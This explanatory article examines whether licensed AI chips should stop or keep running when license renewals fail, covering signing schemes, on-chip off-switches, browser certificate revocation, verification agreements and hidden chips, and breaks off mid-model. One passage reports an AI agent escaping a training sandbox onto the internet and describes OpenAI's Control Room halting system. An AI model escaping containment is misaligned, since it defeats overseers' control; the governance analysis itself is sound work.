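# Should licensed AI chips stop or keep running when their approvers are unavailable?

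## Licensed AI chips and the ways an approval can fail to arrive

A licensed AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models that works normally only while it holds a valid license. The license is a cryptographically signed message that lets the chip run for a set time or a set amount of work, and the bodies whose signatures count toward it are its approvers. Several researchers have proposed such chips so that a regulator or a group of states can keep some control over large-scale AI computing after the hardware leaves the factory. A license lapses when it expires without a valid renewal, and the proposals differ on what the chip should do next.

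Nobody yet runs AI chips under licenses that expire unless renewed, but every proposal for such licenses has to specify what the chips do when a renewal doesn't arrive. Consider a hypothetical data center whose licenses expire at midnight on Friday. Its operator requested renewals on Monday, as it does every week, but none has come by Friday afternoon. The approvers' servers may be down, the officials who hold the signing keys may be quarrelling, or someone may have decided that this data center should stop. Its machines might be running a hospital's software or training a model that a regulator considers dangerous. At midnight they will do whatever their designers decided in advance.

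### Why governments look to chips

Chips are physical objects, unlike training data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and send across the world. Very few companies can make the best chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that the trade is concentrated in TSMC, which manufactures the chips, Nvidia, which designs them, and a handful of equipment makers such as ASML. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centers, so rules aimed at them would affect little else. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a great deal of power, and that the number of operations gives a rough measure of what a model can do. That measure is becoming less accurate because better algorithms keep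 reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, but an export control acts at the moment of sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. American officials had no reliable way of knowing who held a chip once it had gone abroad. If those chips had needed regular license renewals, the smuggler would have had to keep requesting them.

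Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that refusing to renew a time-limited license is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block a "stop" signal. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) compares this to a dead man's switch, which halts a train when the driver lets go of the lever, whether on purpose or after fainting. An expired license likewise stops the chip without the owner's cooperation, whether the approver has refused to renew it or is unable to.

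### What a license contains and who signs it

O'Gara and colleagues describe a license that sets how much work a chip may do. It includes an identification number, the number of the chip it is meant for, and a signature. The chip's number keeps an owner from using one license on several chips. The license's number rises with each issue, and the chip rejects any license with a lower number than the last one it used, so an old license cannot be reused. A meter on the chip counts the work, and a throttling mechanism cuts the chip's performance when no valid license is present. These licenses are unrelated to export licenses, which are legal permissions to ship goods.

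The meter could count hours, energy, data moved to memory, or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor). The choice matters in the Friday case because a license that counts time expires at a moment everyone knows in advance, while one that counts operations runs out sooner in a busy data center than in an idle one. With a license that counts operations, two neighboring chips may lapse on different days.

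The signature depends on two mathematically linked numbers called keys. The approver keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of the license. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the text, but cannot use that key to produce a new signature. If an owner changes a single digit of the allowance, the check fails. Petrie would wire the public key permanently into the chip's circuits, so an owner who opened the chip and read everything in it still could not forge a license. A thief who stole the private key could issue unlimited licenses, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of it would disable the chips for good.

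To prevent a single thief or government from deciding alone, a design can name several approvers and accept a license only if enough of them have signed. Under a k-of-n rule, a license needs signatures from any k of the n named approvers. Petrie and colleagues mention versions that require signatures from one government in a set, a majority, or all of them.

If renewing a license requires signatures from k of n approvers, a forger must steal k keys, and n − k + 1 silent approvers are enough to block a renewal. When all five of five approvers must sign, a forger needs five keys, but one silent approver blocks the renewal. When three of five suffice, forgery takes three keys and blocking takes three silent approvers. When any one suffices, a forger needs only one key, and a renewal is blocked only if all five are silent. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so each additional key a forger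 must steal reduces by one the number of silent approvers needed to block a renewal.

### An expiring license and an expiring ruleset

Petrie and colleagues propose the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a tamper-protected enclosure that holds the AI chip and a second processor, which checks what the chip does and can restrict it. An operating license, which can expire, permits a particular device or user to operate, or to carry out certain actions such as very large training runs. An authority can withhold the license from a developer who has broken a regulation and grant it to everyone else.

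The ruleset is the list of restrictions that the second processor enforces, and it is normally the same for all users. It comes as firmware, the low-level software built into a device, and it too can expire. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example, after which the second processor would block the chip until the owner installed an update.

Rules are made to expire because operators may not update them voluntarily. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report on engineering, notes that voluntary updates are good enough if the chip only provides attestation, meaning signed reports about its own state, because each report identifies the version in force. Voluntary updates can't guarantee compliance with new rules, since an operator who dislikes a rule can decline to install it.

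Another companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), sketches a basic arrangement in which all approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must sign any rule change. Each update specifies its lifetime. A smaller fraction, such as a majority, can sign a lifetime extension, which keeps the current rules in force for longer.

A missing ruleset would affect far more chips than a missing license. If the Friday data center lacks only its operating licenses, other data centers keep working. But a ruleset expires on the same date for every chip in the world that runs the same update, so a dispute among a few governments that lets it lapse would affect the whole industry.

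### Stopping, carrying on, or doing less

A chip that stops when its license lapses is fail-closed. Petrie's off-switch works this way. Circuits spread across the chip hold an allowance that falls with use, and they halt the operations they control when it reaches zero. A chip that keeps running normally after a lapse is fail-open. Its license then serves mainly as a record, and any enforcement has to come from people, through inspections or penalties. Builders face a similar choice with electric locks, since a fire exit should open when the power fails but a vault should stay shut.

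A middle option is reduced operation, in which the chip might run much more slowly or accept only small jobs. Petrie and colleagues describe a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of permitted computations to which a chip returns after a lapse and which no approver can take away. They liken it to a bill of rights. It could allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, or specific tasks that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a known model with known safeguards. The hospital's software might keep running after Friday midnight under such a rule, if authorities had already signed it as safe. But nobody could reliably force owners to replace a baseline ruleset, so a loophole in it might stay open for the life of the chip.

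### Four causes of a missing renewal

The simplest cause of a missing approval is a broken connection. The approvers may have signed the license on time, but the data center cannot reach the server that holds it. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, which leaves time for repairs, and other ways to deliver them, including satellite links and storage devices carried in by hand. Some operators keep their machines off the internet to protect their models from theft, so they would need hand delivery every time.

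Approvers may also be unable to act, even if the connection works. An attack can take down the computers that sign approvals, or a war can scatter the people authorized to use them. In the extreme case, the keys are destroyed. Petrie would guard against this by keeping encrypted backups in several places and holding the keys in specialized secure hardware.

Approvers can also all be available but unable to agree. Suppose five governments must sign each new ruleset, and one wants a stricter limit on training than the other four will accept. Unless enough of them sign an extension, the current ruleset will expire while they argue, even though none of them has decided that the world's AI chips should stop.

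The mechanism exists to let approvers deliberately refuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" on AI development, with governments or an international body denying renewals based on current risk levels, a user's legal status or a failure to follow safety rules. Whoever holds this power could also use it to put pressure on a rival, and Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because of that leverage. If all governments must sign and they disagree, a single refusal causes a deadlock, which the others may not regard as a decision.

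The chip cannot distinguish these situations. In each one, its allowance is spent or its expiry date has passed, and no message with a valid signature has arrived. It cannot safely rely on other evidence, because the owner controls its connection to the outside world and can fake that evidence. An owner whose request was refused could make the refusal look exactly like an outage by unplugging a cable.

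Even if approvers could send more detailed messages, a chip could not reliably tell why a signature is missing. If approvers signed a notice of refusal, the chip's owner would not pass it on. A signed notice that approvers are having technical trouble and that chips should continue would itself be a renewal, so it would require approvers who can sign and a working channel. People outside may know exactly why the signature is missing, but their knowledge cannot affect the chip until someone with a recognized key signs something.

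The default therefore has to be set before the lapse, either in the hardware or in the last ruleset the approvers signed, and the same default has to cover all four causes. A fail-closed chip will stop working for a hospital whose cable has been cut, while a fail-open chip will keep working for a developer whom every approver wanted to stop.

### How far the proposals have got

Ansari's April 2026 survey gives the clearest account of what exists. It sorts 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have production systems or functional prototypes, and "near-term" ones still need engineering work but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" mechanisms are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to a working device. Five of the 20 mechanisms bear directly on expiring licenses.

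| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| License-based remote attestation | Near-term on existing commercial security features; requires R&D to withstand states | Building blocks on sale |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires R&D | Circuit-level design on paper |
| Remote slowdown or disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Described |
| Licensing of computation enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | Described, chiefly in the flexHEG proposals |
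| Joint cryptographic control by several parties | Speculative | Described; no prototype |

Ansari worked from published literature and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so a chip company's private work could be further along than the table suggests.

Some of the technology that licensed AI chips would need already exists. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused into it at manufacture, checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and counts many of the quantities that a license might limit. Intel sells licenses that unlock certain functions of its processors under the name Intel On Demand, which shows that customers will accept a chip whose abilities depend on a signed permission. Neither product solves the harder problem of protecting a chip's operation from an owner with physical access and a laboratory. The H100's protections were designed for tenants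 sharing a cloud.

No government appears to require expiring licenses on AI chips as of December 2026. The laws in Ansari's survey rely on reporting thresholds and export controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have cleared the US Chip Security Act to be added to the annual defense bill. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported chips.

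A legal requirement would take years to reach most machines. Ansari repeats a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began in December 2026, enough chips would have the mechanisms between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Faster design tools might shorten the development, but they would do less to hurry owners into replacing chips they have already paid for.

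Joint control is the least developed part, and proposals for international licensing depend on it most. Ansari lists how to handle a signatory who does not respond among its major open questions, along with how to manage the keys and choose the signatories.

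## Stopping when permission runs out

Fail-closed licensing, the strictest option, stops a chip whenever its license isn't renewed, even if the approvers meant to renew it and couldn't. Its advocates accept these shutdowns because they doubt that any other default gives a regulator a working off-switch for a chip in someone else's possession.

### Why a stop message is not enough

The argument for fail-closed chips, which stop when their permission expires, is that owners can block stop orders. A chip that runs until it receives a stop order will keep running if its owner blocks every order. A fail-closed chip needs new permission to keep running, so an owner who blocks its messages causes it to stop once the current permission expires.

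Sending the stop order by another route would not solve this. As Petrie points out, the chips may be in unknown places, physically shielded and offline. A regular broadcast announcing that no stop order is in force would work only if the chips had to receive it to keep running, which would make the broadcast a renewal.

In the flexHEG proposal, Petrie and colleagues describe a chip that enters a restricted mode unless it can confirm its location by exchanging signals with a trusted landmark, such as a server at a known site. The landmark's operator could disable a particular chip by not responding to it. To limit that power, they suggest making the chip's requests anonymous or letting it use landmarks run by several different states. They would also isolate the mechanism that wipes or destroys a chip after tampering so that nobody could trigger it remotely, which would leave withholding permission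 as the only way to stop a chip from a distance.

The argument for stopping is strongest for stolen and smuggled chips, such as the 2,400 that went to China through a Malaysian shell company. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) explains that if an inspector found chips missing from a data center, a regulator could refuse to issue more licenses for them. The chips would stop working once their existing licenses ran out, without anyone having to find them.

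The argument for stopping shows only that a chip must at some point do less than before if losing a license is to affect an unwilling owner. That leaves room for a grace period or a slower mode. The argument also assumes that the owner can't alter the chip. And because the chip stops only when its license expires, a regulator who discovers a danger an hour after issuing a one-week license may have to wait out the rest of the week.

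### When the operator cooperates

A regulator whose inspectors can enter a data center has other ways to stop the chips there. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that shutting down an AI system is fairly straightforward if it runs only in data centers, and much harder if it has spread to personal computers. They rate data center controls as highly ready, meaning that there is no technical obstacle to using them. They give controls built into chips their lowest rating, meaning that the technology lacks even working prototypes. A government that knows where its country's large data centers are, and can send people to them, therefore needs expiring licenses less than one trying to control chips abroad.

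Even a cooperative owner may not be able to stop an AI quickly, however. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated. OpenAI owned the machines and wanted to stop the agent, but doing so took two and a half hours.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster method, a central system that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), explains the steps. Monitoring software sends Control Room the identification number of a job that should stop. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission,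 and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions temporarily so that the software doesn't have to check afresh each time. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, every request fails until it is working again.

OpenAI controls its own network, so it could have relied on stop messages alone, but it chose a permission check that fails closed. The cached permission works much like a license that lasts for seconds. It can be that short because the approver and the machines belong to the same company, which also bears the disruption if a breakdown halts its research. A regulator in another country, signing licenses for thousands of data centers, would have to make them last far longer to allow for breakdowns.

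Control Room also can't assure an outsider that a job will stop, because OpenAI runs the software and could change it to keep the job going. To stop a company against its will, a regulator needs either people at the building or a check that the company can't remove.

### A license checked by firmware

In a 2024 paper, Petrie looks for the quickest way to build such a check. The mechanism is entirely in firmware, so manufacturers could add it to chips they have already sold. It is a form of offline licensing, in which the chip reads licenses from its own memory and needs no live connection to the regulator.

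The paper's sample license permits 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under eight days. Petrie prefers clock cycles to finer measures of work because every AI chip can count them and the aim is only to switch chips on or off. Many chips also have several clocks, and a mismatch between them could reveal tampering.

A chip with this firmware would go through the following steps:

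1. At start-up, the chip checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks the license's device ID, license ID and signature, and that the allowance is a sensible number. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware.
3. If it finds no license that passes, it displays an error, requests a new license and does no computing.
4. If a license passes, the chip permanently records the license ID, adds the allowance to its usage meter and works normally.
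5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

The permanent record in the fourth step needs memory that the owner can't rewrite. One candidate is a set of tiny fuses on the chip, each of which can be blown only once. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years would need licenses lasting about 18 days on average. The limited number of fuses could therefore make very short licenses impractical, even if the regulator wanted them.

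Switching the chip off also erases the rest of the current license. An operator who restarts a machine one day into an eight-day license loses the other seven days. The chip could store several licenses so that a restart or a late renewal doesn't interrupt work, but owners might then hoard licenses.

Petrie would have a regulator decide who gets a license and sign the licenses, while chip manufacturers could distribute them from servers they already run. He thinks manufacturers probably should not make that decision, because they might be reluctant to refuse their own customers. Owners of machines kept off the internet could email a list of their device IDs.

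Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that the scheme could be in use within a year. He thought it was probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because those had to detect a particular kind of work. The scheme may have gone unadopted since then more because of low demand than because of engineering problems, since few buyers would ask for a chip that can stop unless a law required it.

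Petrie acknowledges that all of the design's protection depends on a few checks in one place, and that an owner with physical access and costly equipment might defeat them. Doing so reliably on thousands of chips would be harder, so he considers the firmware version a useful stopgap until manufacturers can build the check into the chip's circuits.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block contains a random number generator, a circuit for checking signatures, a counter for its allowance, and a small piece of the chip's ordinary machinery. That piece might add numbers, or send data left when an address begins with 0 and right when it begins with 1. The chip can't compute correctly without these pieces, so removing the blocks would ruin it.

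When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a random number, and the chip collects these numbers and sends them to the approver, usually through the chip's owner. The approver signs a license for each number. The block checks the license against the number it generated and, if they match, adds to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

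The random number prevents old licenses from being reused, as the permanent record did in the firmware design. Each license is valid for only one number, so an old one is useless unless a block happens to generate that number again. The numbers are 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance of such a repeat at about one in 10<sup>25</sup>, even after approvers have issued 36 trillion licenses. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use that many in five years if every block needed two a day.

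The blocks would take up little space. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, the basic units of a digital circuit, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows just under 40,000 transistors for the whole block, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

The engineering effort would cost more than the silicon. Thousands of extra blocks complicate a chip's layout, and the leading chip designers would have to agree to include them. Faults in the blocks could stop a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong. Each renewal also requires the chip to send out data, which may worry operators who isolate their machines to prevent leaks. Petrie estimates this data at about 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 blocks sending 128 bits each would produce 160 kilobytes.

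The large number of blocks is meant to reverse the advantage that attackers usually have in computer security, where they need to succeed only once. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them, and then repeat the work on every other chip. Petrie's main aim is to prevent a secret project with a billion dollars to spend from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization. Resisting a government that has the chips in its own laboratories is a more ambitious goal.

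Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that one flaw wouldn't defeat them all. In one variant, a counter in write-once memory replaces the random number, and about 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years. In another, which uses no cryptography, the approver and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and a valid license must contain the 50 that the block specifies. Each license reveals part of the secret, so he would issue these licenses monthly.

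Tampering remains possible despite these precautions. The design has not been built, so nobody has measured how much effort it would take to defeat.

Under the firmware design, the Friday data center's chips could restart after a power cut by using licenses already in memory. Under the 2025 design, they would need fresh approval after every restart, because every block starts at zero. Approvers couldn't sign a license in advance, because the random number it depends on wouldn't exist yet. If the power failed on Wednesday while the approvers were offline, the data center would stay down even though its licenses had been good until Friday. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days as a remedy for a broken connection, but these would help only the chips that stay switched on. The variant with a counter might avoid this problem, since an approver could predict the next number and sign a license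 for it early, but then owners could stockpile licenses again.

### What happened when browsers failed open

The closest evidence from working systems comes from web certificates. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that links the site's name to a public key. Organizations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and browsers check them before treating a connection as secure. In 2011 a certificate typically lasted a year or two. If a thief stole the site's private key during that time, the authority could revoke the certificate, and browsers could find out by contacting the authority's servers.

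Browser makers chose to accept certificates even when those servers didn't answer. Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome, tested the result in *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog, ImperialViolet. He wrote a small program that passed on ordinary web traffic but answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 loaded the page with no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 also loaded it, but removed a label that marked a stricter class of certificate. Chrome on Windows showed a warning icon, but it used the same icon for a more common problem, and Langley expected most people to ignore it. Chrome blocked the page if the site had told browsers to insist on secure connections, but Langley later changed this behavior.

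The browser makers had good reason not to insist on an answer, because a breakdown at one large authority would then have cut people off from much of the web. Langley thought a six-hour outage at Verisign, then a major authority, could make websites reconsider using secure connections at all. He gave a more everyday example in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). Wi-Fi networks in places like hotels often require users to sign in on a secure page while blocking every other site, including the authority's, so a strict browser would have refused to open the sign-in page.

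The remaining protection depended on where the attacker was. An attacker close to the website's servers on the network could intercept all of the site's visitors but usually couldn't interfere with their connections to the certificate authority, so the checks would show that the certificate had been revoked. An attacker close to the user, such as on an open Wi-Fi network, could block the check and keep using the stolen key. Langley compared the checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. They were also slow, averaging nearly a second when they succeeded, and they revealed to the authority which sites a person was visiting. Google planned to turn them off in Chrome.

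People argued about this again in 2014, when Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, led websites to replace large numbers of certificates. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* confirms that browsers by default still accepted a revoked certificate if the online check failed. It adds that some browsers also downloaded lists of revoked certificates, and that a list saved earlier could protect someone who later joined an untrusted network. *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, from the security software company Gibson Research (GRC), defends an optional Firefox setting that rejected a certificate whenever the check failed. The company had used the setting without a problem since it first became available. Langley still disagreed, and wrote in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that users who switched on the checks would be no safer.

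GRC found strict checking bearable in daily use, but one company's experience can't show what would have happened to everyone else during a long failure at a major authority, which was Langley's main worry. Saved lists help only someone who downloaded the right list before the attacker took over the connection. Neither point justifies the default setting, which an attacker could defeat by blocking the check.

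Langley proposed two solutions. One, which Chrome adopted, was to send browsers a list of important revocations through their normal updates. An attacker could still block the updates, but would have to do so continuously from the moment of revocation, rather than just during the attack. The other was to replace revocation with certificates that lasted only a few days, which the authority could cancel by not renewing them. Nobody would notice if the authority was down for six hours, and only an outage lasting days would cause trouble.

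The second idea works like an expiring license, and the industry has since moved toward it. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate in stages, reaching 47 days by 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit authority, now offers certificates that last about six days.

### Why chips are harder than browsers

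A browser protects its users, who want that protection, from an outsider who usually controls their connection only for a while. A licensed chip is meant to restrain the owner of the machine it sits in, and the owner controls the connection all the time.

This makes stop messages even less reliable for chips than revocation checks were for browsers. A thief with a stolen website key had to get onto the victim's network to block a revocation check, while a chip's owner can block stop messages by changing a setting on their own network equipment. Chrome's list of revocations was an improvement because few attackers can block a stranger's updates for weeks, but a chip's owner can block messages for weeks as easily as for a minute.

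Expiry is also easier to enforce in a browser than on a chip. The browser compares the date on a certificate with the computer's clock, which the user has no reason to set wrong. A chip's owner would have a strong incentive to tamper with the clock, so Petrie's designs rely on usage meters and random numbers instead of the date. Short-lived certificates are good evidence that computers can renew permissions automatically every few days on a very large scale, but weak evidence that an expiry date will stop an owner who wants to get around it.

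Strictness can also be more disruptive for chips than for browsers. A person whose browser rejects a certificate loses access to one site and can try another browser, whereas a data center whose licenses lapse may lose all of its computing at once. Browser makers were lenient partly because strictness would have driven people away, and chip makers would face the same pressure if customers could buy equally good chips that keep running when their licenses lapse. Petrie suggests that governments could counter this pressure by letting manufacturers sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

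## Running on without renewal and relying on verification

A fail-open chip keeps working when its approvers are unavailable, so something other than the chip has to make its owner follow the rules. In the most developed proposal, governments would do this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, calls it a verification-based agreement. A group of states, ideally including every state that can make AI chips, would fit flexHEG processors to a large share of their data center chips and use them to prove that they were keeping to agreed limits. If a state broke the limits, or stopped proving that it kept them, its chips would keep running, but the other states would retaliate, probably by abandoning the limits themselves.

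### How chips would account for their work

Suppose an agreement caps the number of operations anyone may use to train a model. In the scheme Petrie and colleagues describe, the second processor beside each AI chip signs a receipt for every result, recording how many operations went into it. The receipt travels with the result to the next chip. When training ends, the processors combine the receipts into one signed statement that training took fewer operations than the cap, without revealing the exact number or the model's design.

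Each processor keeps a separate tally for every chip that contributed to a result, so that it doesn't count the same work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back marked 3,000. If the first chip kept a single running total, it would add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and show 5,000 operations, when only 3,000 had been performed.

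Receipts can also show that something didn't happen. A developer could rule out a forbidden training run by producing receipts for all the work its chips did and showing that they add up to the data center's full capacity. The processors would also sign for the hours when a chip was idle or switched off. This works only for chips that other governments know about.

Parts of this exist. Nvidia's H100 can sign reports about the software it loads, but Ansari judges that using such reports for governance still requires R&D, partly because attackers can extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use and timing. Researchers have also used existing hardware to prototype private evaluations, in which a tester measures a model's performance without seeing the model or revealing the test to its developer. An essay from IFP, an American think tank, estimates that it would take a three-year, $30 million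 program to develop a full flexHEG-style system into a mature prototype that industry could take over.

A chip that only reports is easier to build than one that also enforces rules, and it gives governments no new power to switch anything off. Its owner knows what each report contains and can refuse to send it.

### Updates that owners can decline

When updates are voluntary, governments depend on attestations to see who has installed them. An owner could try to cheat by installing the new rules, sending an attestation and then going back to the old version. If the chips blocked a return to the old version, a state could delay its update until its rivals had installed theirs, and then it alone could do what the new rules forbid. Frequent attestations would expose both tricks, but only on chips that kept reporting.

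A chip can also enforce rules without requiring updates. Aarne and Petrie point out that restrictions can then only loosen, because owners will install only the updates that give them more freedom. If the approvers disappeared, the chip would keep running under the last rules its owner accepted. Owners could also refuse a later update that required them to disclose their location or other private information.

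However, approvers couldn't tighten the rules if they discovered a new danger, or close a loophole that owners wanted to keep. The chips would therefore have to start out very restricted. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI accident that convinces governments the danger is real but leaves them unsure how far it extends. New chips might then block all jobs above a moderate size, and approvers would add exceptions as they learned which jobs were safe. Owners would have some reason to accept later updates if other chips wouldn't send advanced models to chips that hadn't been updated. But better algorithms might eventually make even the small permitted jobs dangerous, and nobody could lower the limit.

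Petrie and colleagues suggest a compromise called a binding commitment. An owner places rules on its own chips for a fixed term and can't remove them early, and other parties can check that the rules are in force. Two rival states could each commit on condition that the other did the same. They could take turns committing a few chips at a time, so that neither had to commit all its chips first.

Unlike the expiry of a license, the expiry of a binding commitment makes the chip freer, so a missed renewal threatens the agreement but doesn't interrupt computing. Petrie and colleagues propose that the parties renew well before expiry. If two states made six-month commitments and promised to renew them two months early, a state that missed the renewal date would give its rival two months' warning while its own chips were still bound.

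### A ban on hidden levers

Owners have reason to fear a chip that someone else can switch off. Dalrymple (2025), the researcher who originated the flexHEG concept, addressed that fear in the talk *flexHEG*, which listed the requirements a chip must meet to deserve the name. Owners should be able to trust that the hardware won't spy on their data or alter it, whatever updates come later. The chip should work in a building that sends no data out. It should limit an owner's computing only under openly disclosed policies, with no secret way to shut down inference, the running of trained models.

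That last requirement concerns disclosure and doesn't require chips to fail open. A published rule that every chip stops at midnight when its license lapses would satisfy it. Dalrymple also wants authorities to be able to block certain computations whatever the owner does, even if a foreign government is secretly helping them. A chip that kept running under old rules whenever its owner blocked an update would not meet this requirement. He suggests policies might change as often as every ten minutes so authorities could respond to an AI emergency.

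Dalrymple would also let approvers permanently give up the power to impose certain kinds of rules. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this, because someone would have to define a forbidden kind of rule precisely enough for a chip to recognize it. They conclude that the best way to protect owners, at least at first, is probably to build chips that only verify, perhaps with binding commitments, and never force an update.

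### When the reports stop

Under a verification agreement, the Friday data center might owe other governments an attestation by midnight. If none arrived, its machines would keep running, and so would the hospital's software. But officials abroad would have to decide whether a cable had failed, the operator was refusing an improper demand, or the data center had begun a forbidden training run.

The officials can use evidence that a chip can't. They can telephone the operator, study satellite pictures, send an inspector or wait a few days. They can also argue among themselves, or decide to overlook the silence because retaliation would be expensive. The agreement would work better if it settled in advance how long a silence may last, who investigates it and what happens if the explanation is unconvincing.

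Export controls raise the same problem. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) stress that verification detects violations but can't enforce compliance by itself, so it also needs investigators and penalties. They recommend starting with a cheap, continuous location check that measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. An odd result would prompt a video inspection or a visit.

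Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that after smugglers shipped the real servers to China, the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Attestation would have helped, because an empty replica can't sign a message with the missing chip's key.

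### The missing chips problem

Silence from chips is hardest to judge when a government says the chips are gone. A state could move some of its chips to a secret data center and report that they were stolen or lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie call this the missing chips problem. The excuse is believable only because some chips really do disappear, so it becomes less believable as genuine losses become rarer.

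Even a small rate of reported losses could hide a lot of computing. If a state declared a million chips and reported 1% of them missing, 10,000 chips would be unaccounted for. If they were H100s, they would draw about 10 megawatts, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives as roughly the smallest data center that satellites can reliably detect. The state could also split the chips between two sites, each below that size.

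Current records are much too rough to catch a discrepancy of 1%. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's leading AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. As violations come to require less computing, they expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an AI agreement to fail.

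Better record-keeping would help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates two measures as highly feasible: counting chips by their unique identifiers, which could start within a year, and jointly monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data center, which could start within two. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking data center designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plant designs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that police could pose as buyers or sellers to get inside smuggling networks. Timing a chip's replies is less useful because it reveals little about chips in shipment or storage, where an owner might most plausibly claim to have lost them.

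Aarne and Petrie offer another remedy, which is to make chips depend on operating licenses. A state that had really lost some chips could then reassure its rivals by showing that nobody had renewed the chips' licenses. This would be difficult, because proving that no license exists would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key. The chips would also have to need licenses before they went missing, so a purely fail-open system could not use this remedy for its most obvious loophole.

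### The danger of escaping alone

Despite this weakness, Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than one that locks its rules into the chips, because of what happens after someone cheats.

If chips only report and don't shut off, both sides can ignore the limits at any time. A state that catches its rival cheating can start racing the same day, so the rival gains little by cheating first.

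With locked rules, one state might secretly find a firmware flaw that frees many of its chips at once, while its rivals remain bound. The rivals could ask for a new ruleset, but if that needed every approver's signature, the cheating state could refuse to sign. It would then remain the only state free of the rules until the others found their own way out. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of this could make locked rules unacceptable to major states.

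Verification also carries a danger, because each side keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips and could start forbidden work immediately if the agreement collapsed. Locked rules would slow that race, at least if nobody had already broken them.

### Checking the stability model

Aarne and Petrie support their argument with a simple model of two rival states. Each state can keep to the agreement or secretly break it, and once one is caught, both race. The value of continued cooperation is set at 1. Three other numbers matter:

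- W is the value of winning the race, compared with cooperating.
- d is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- p is the probability that the state that cheats first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

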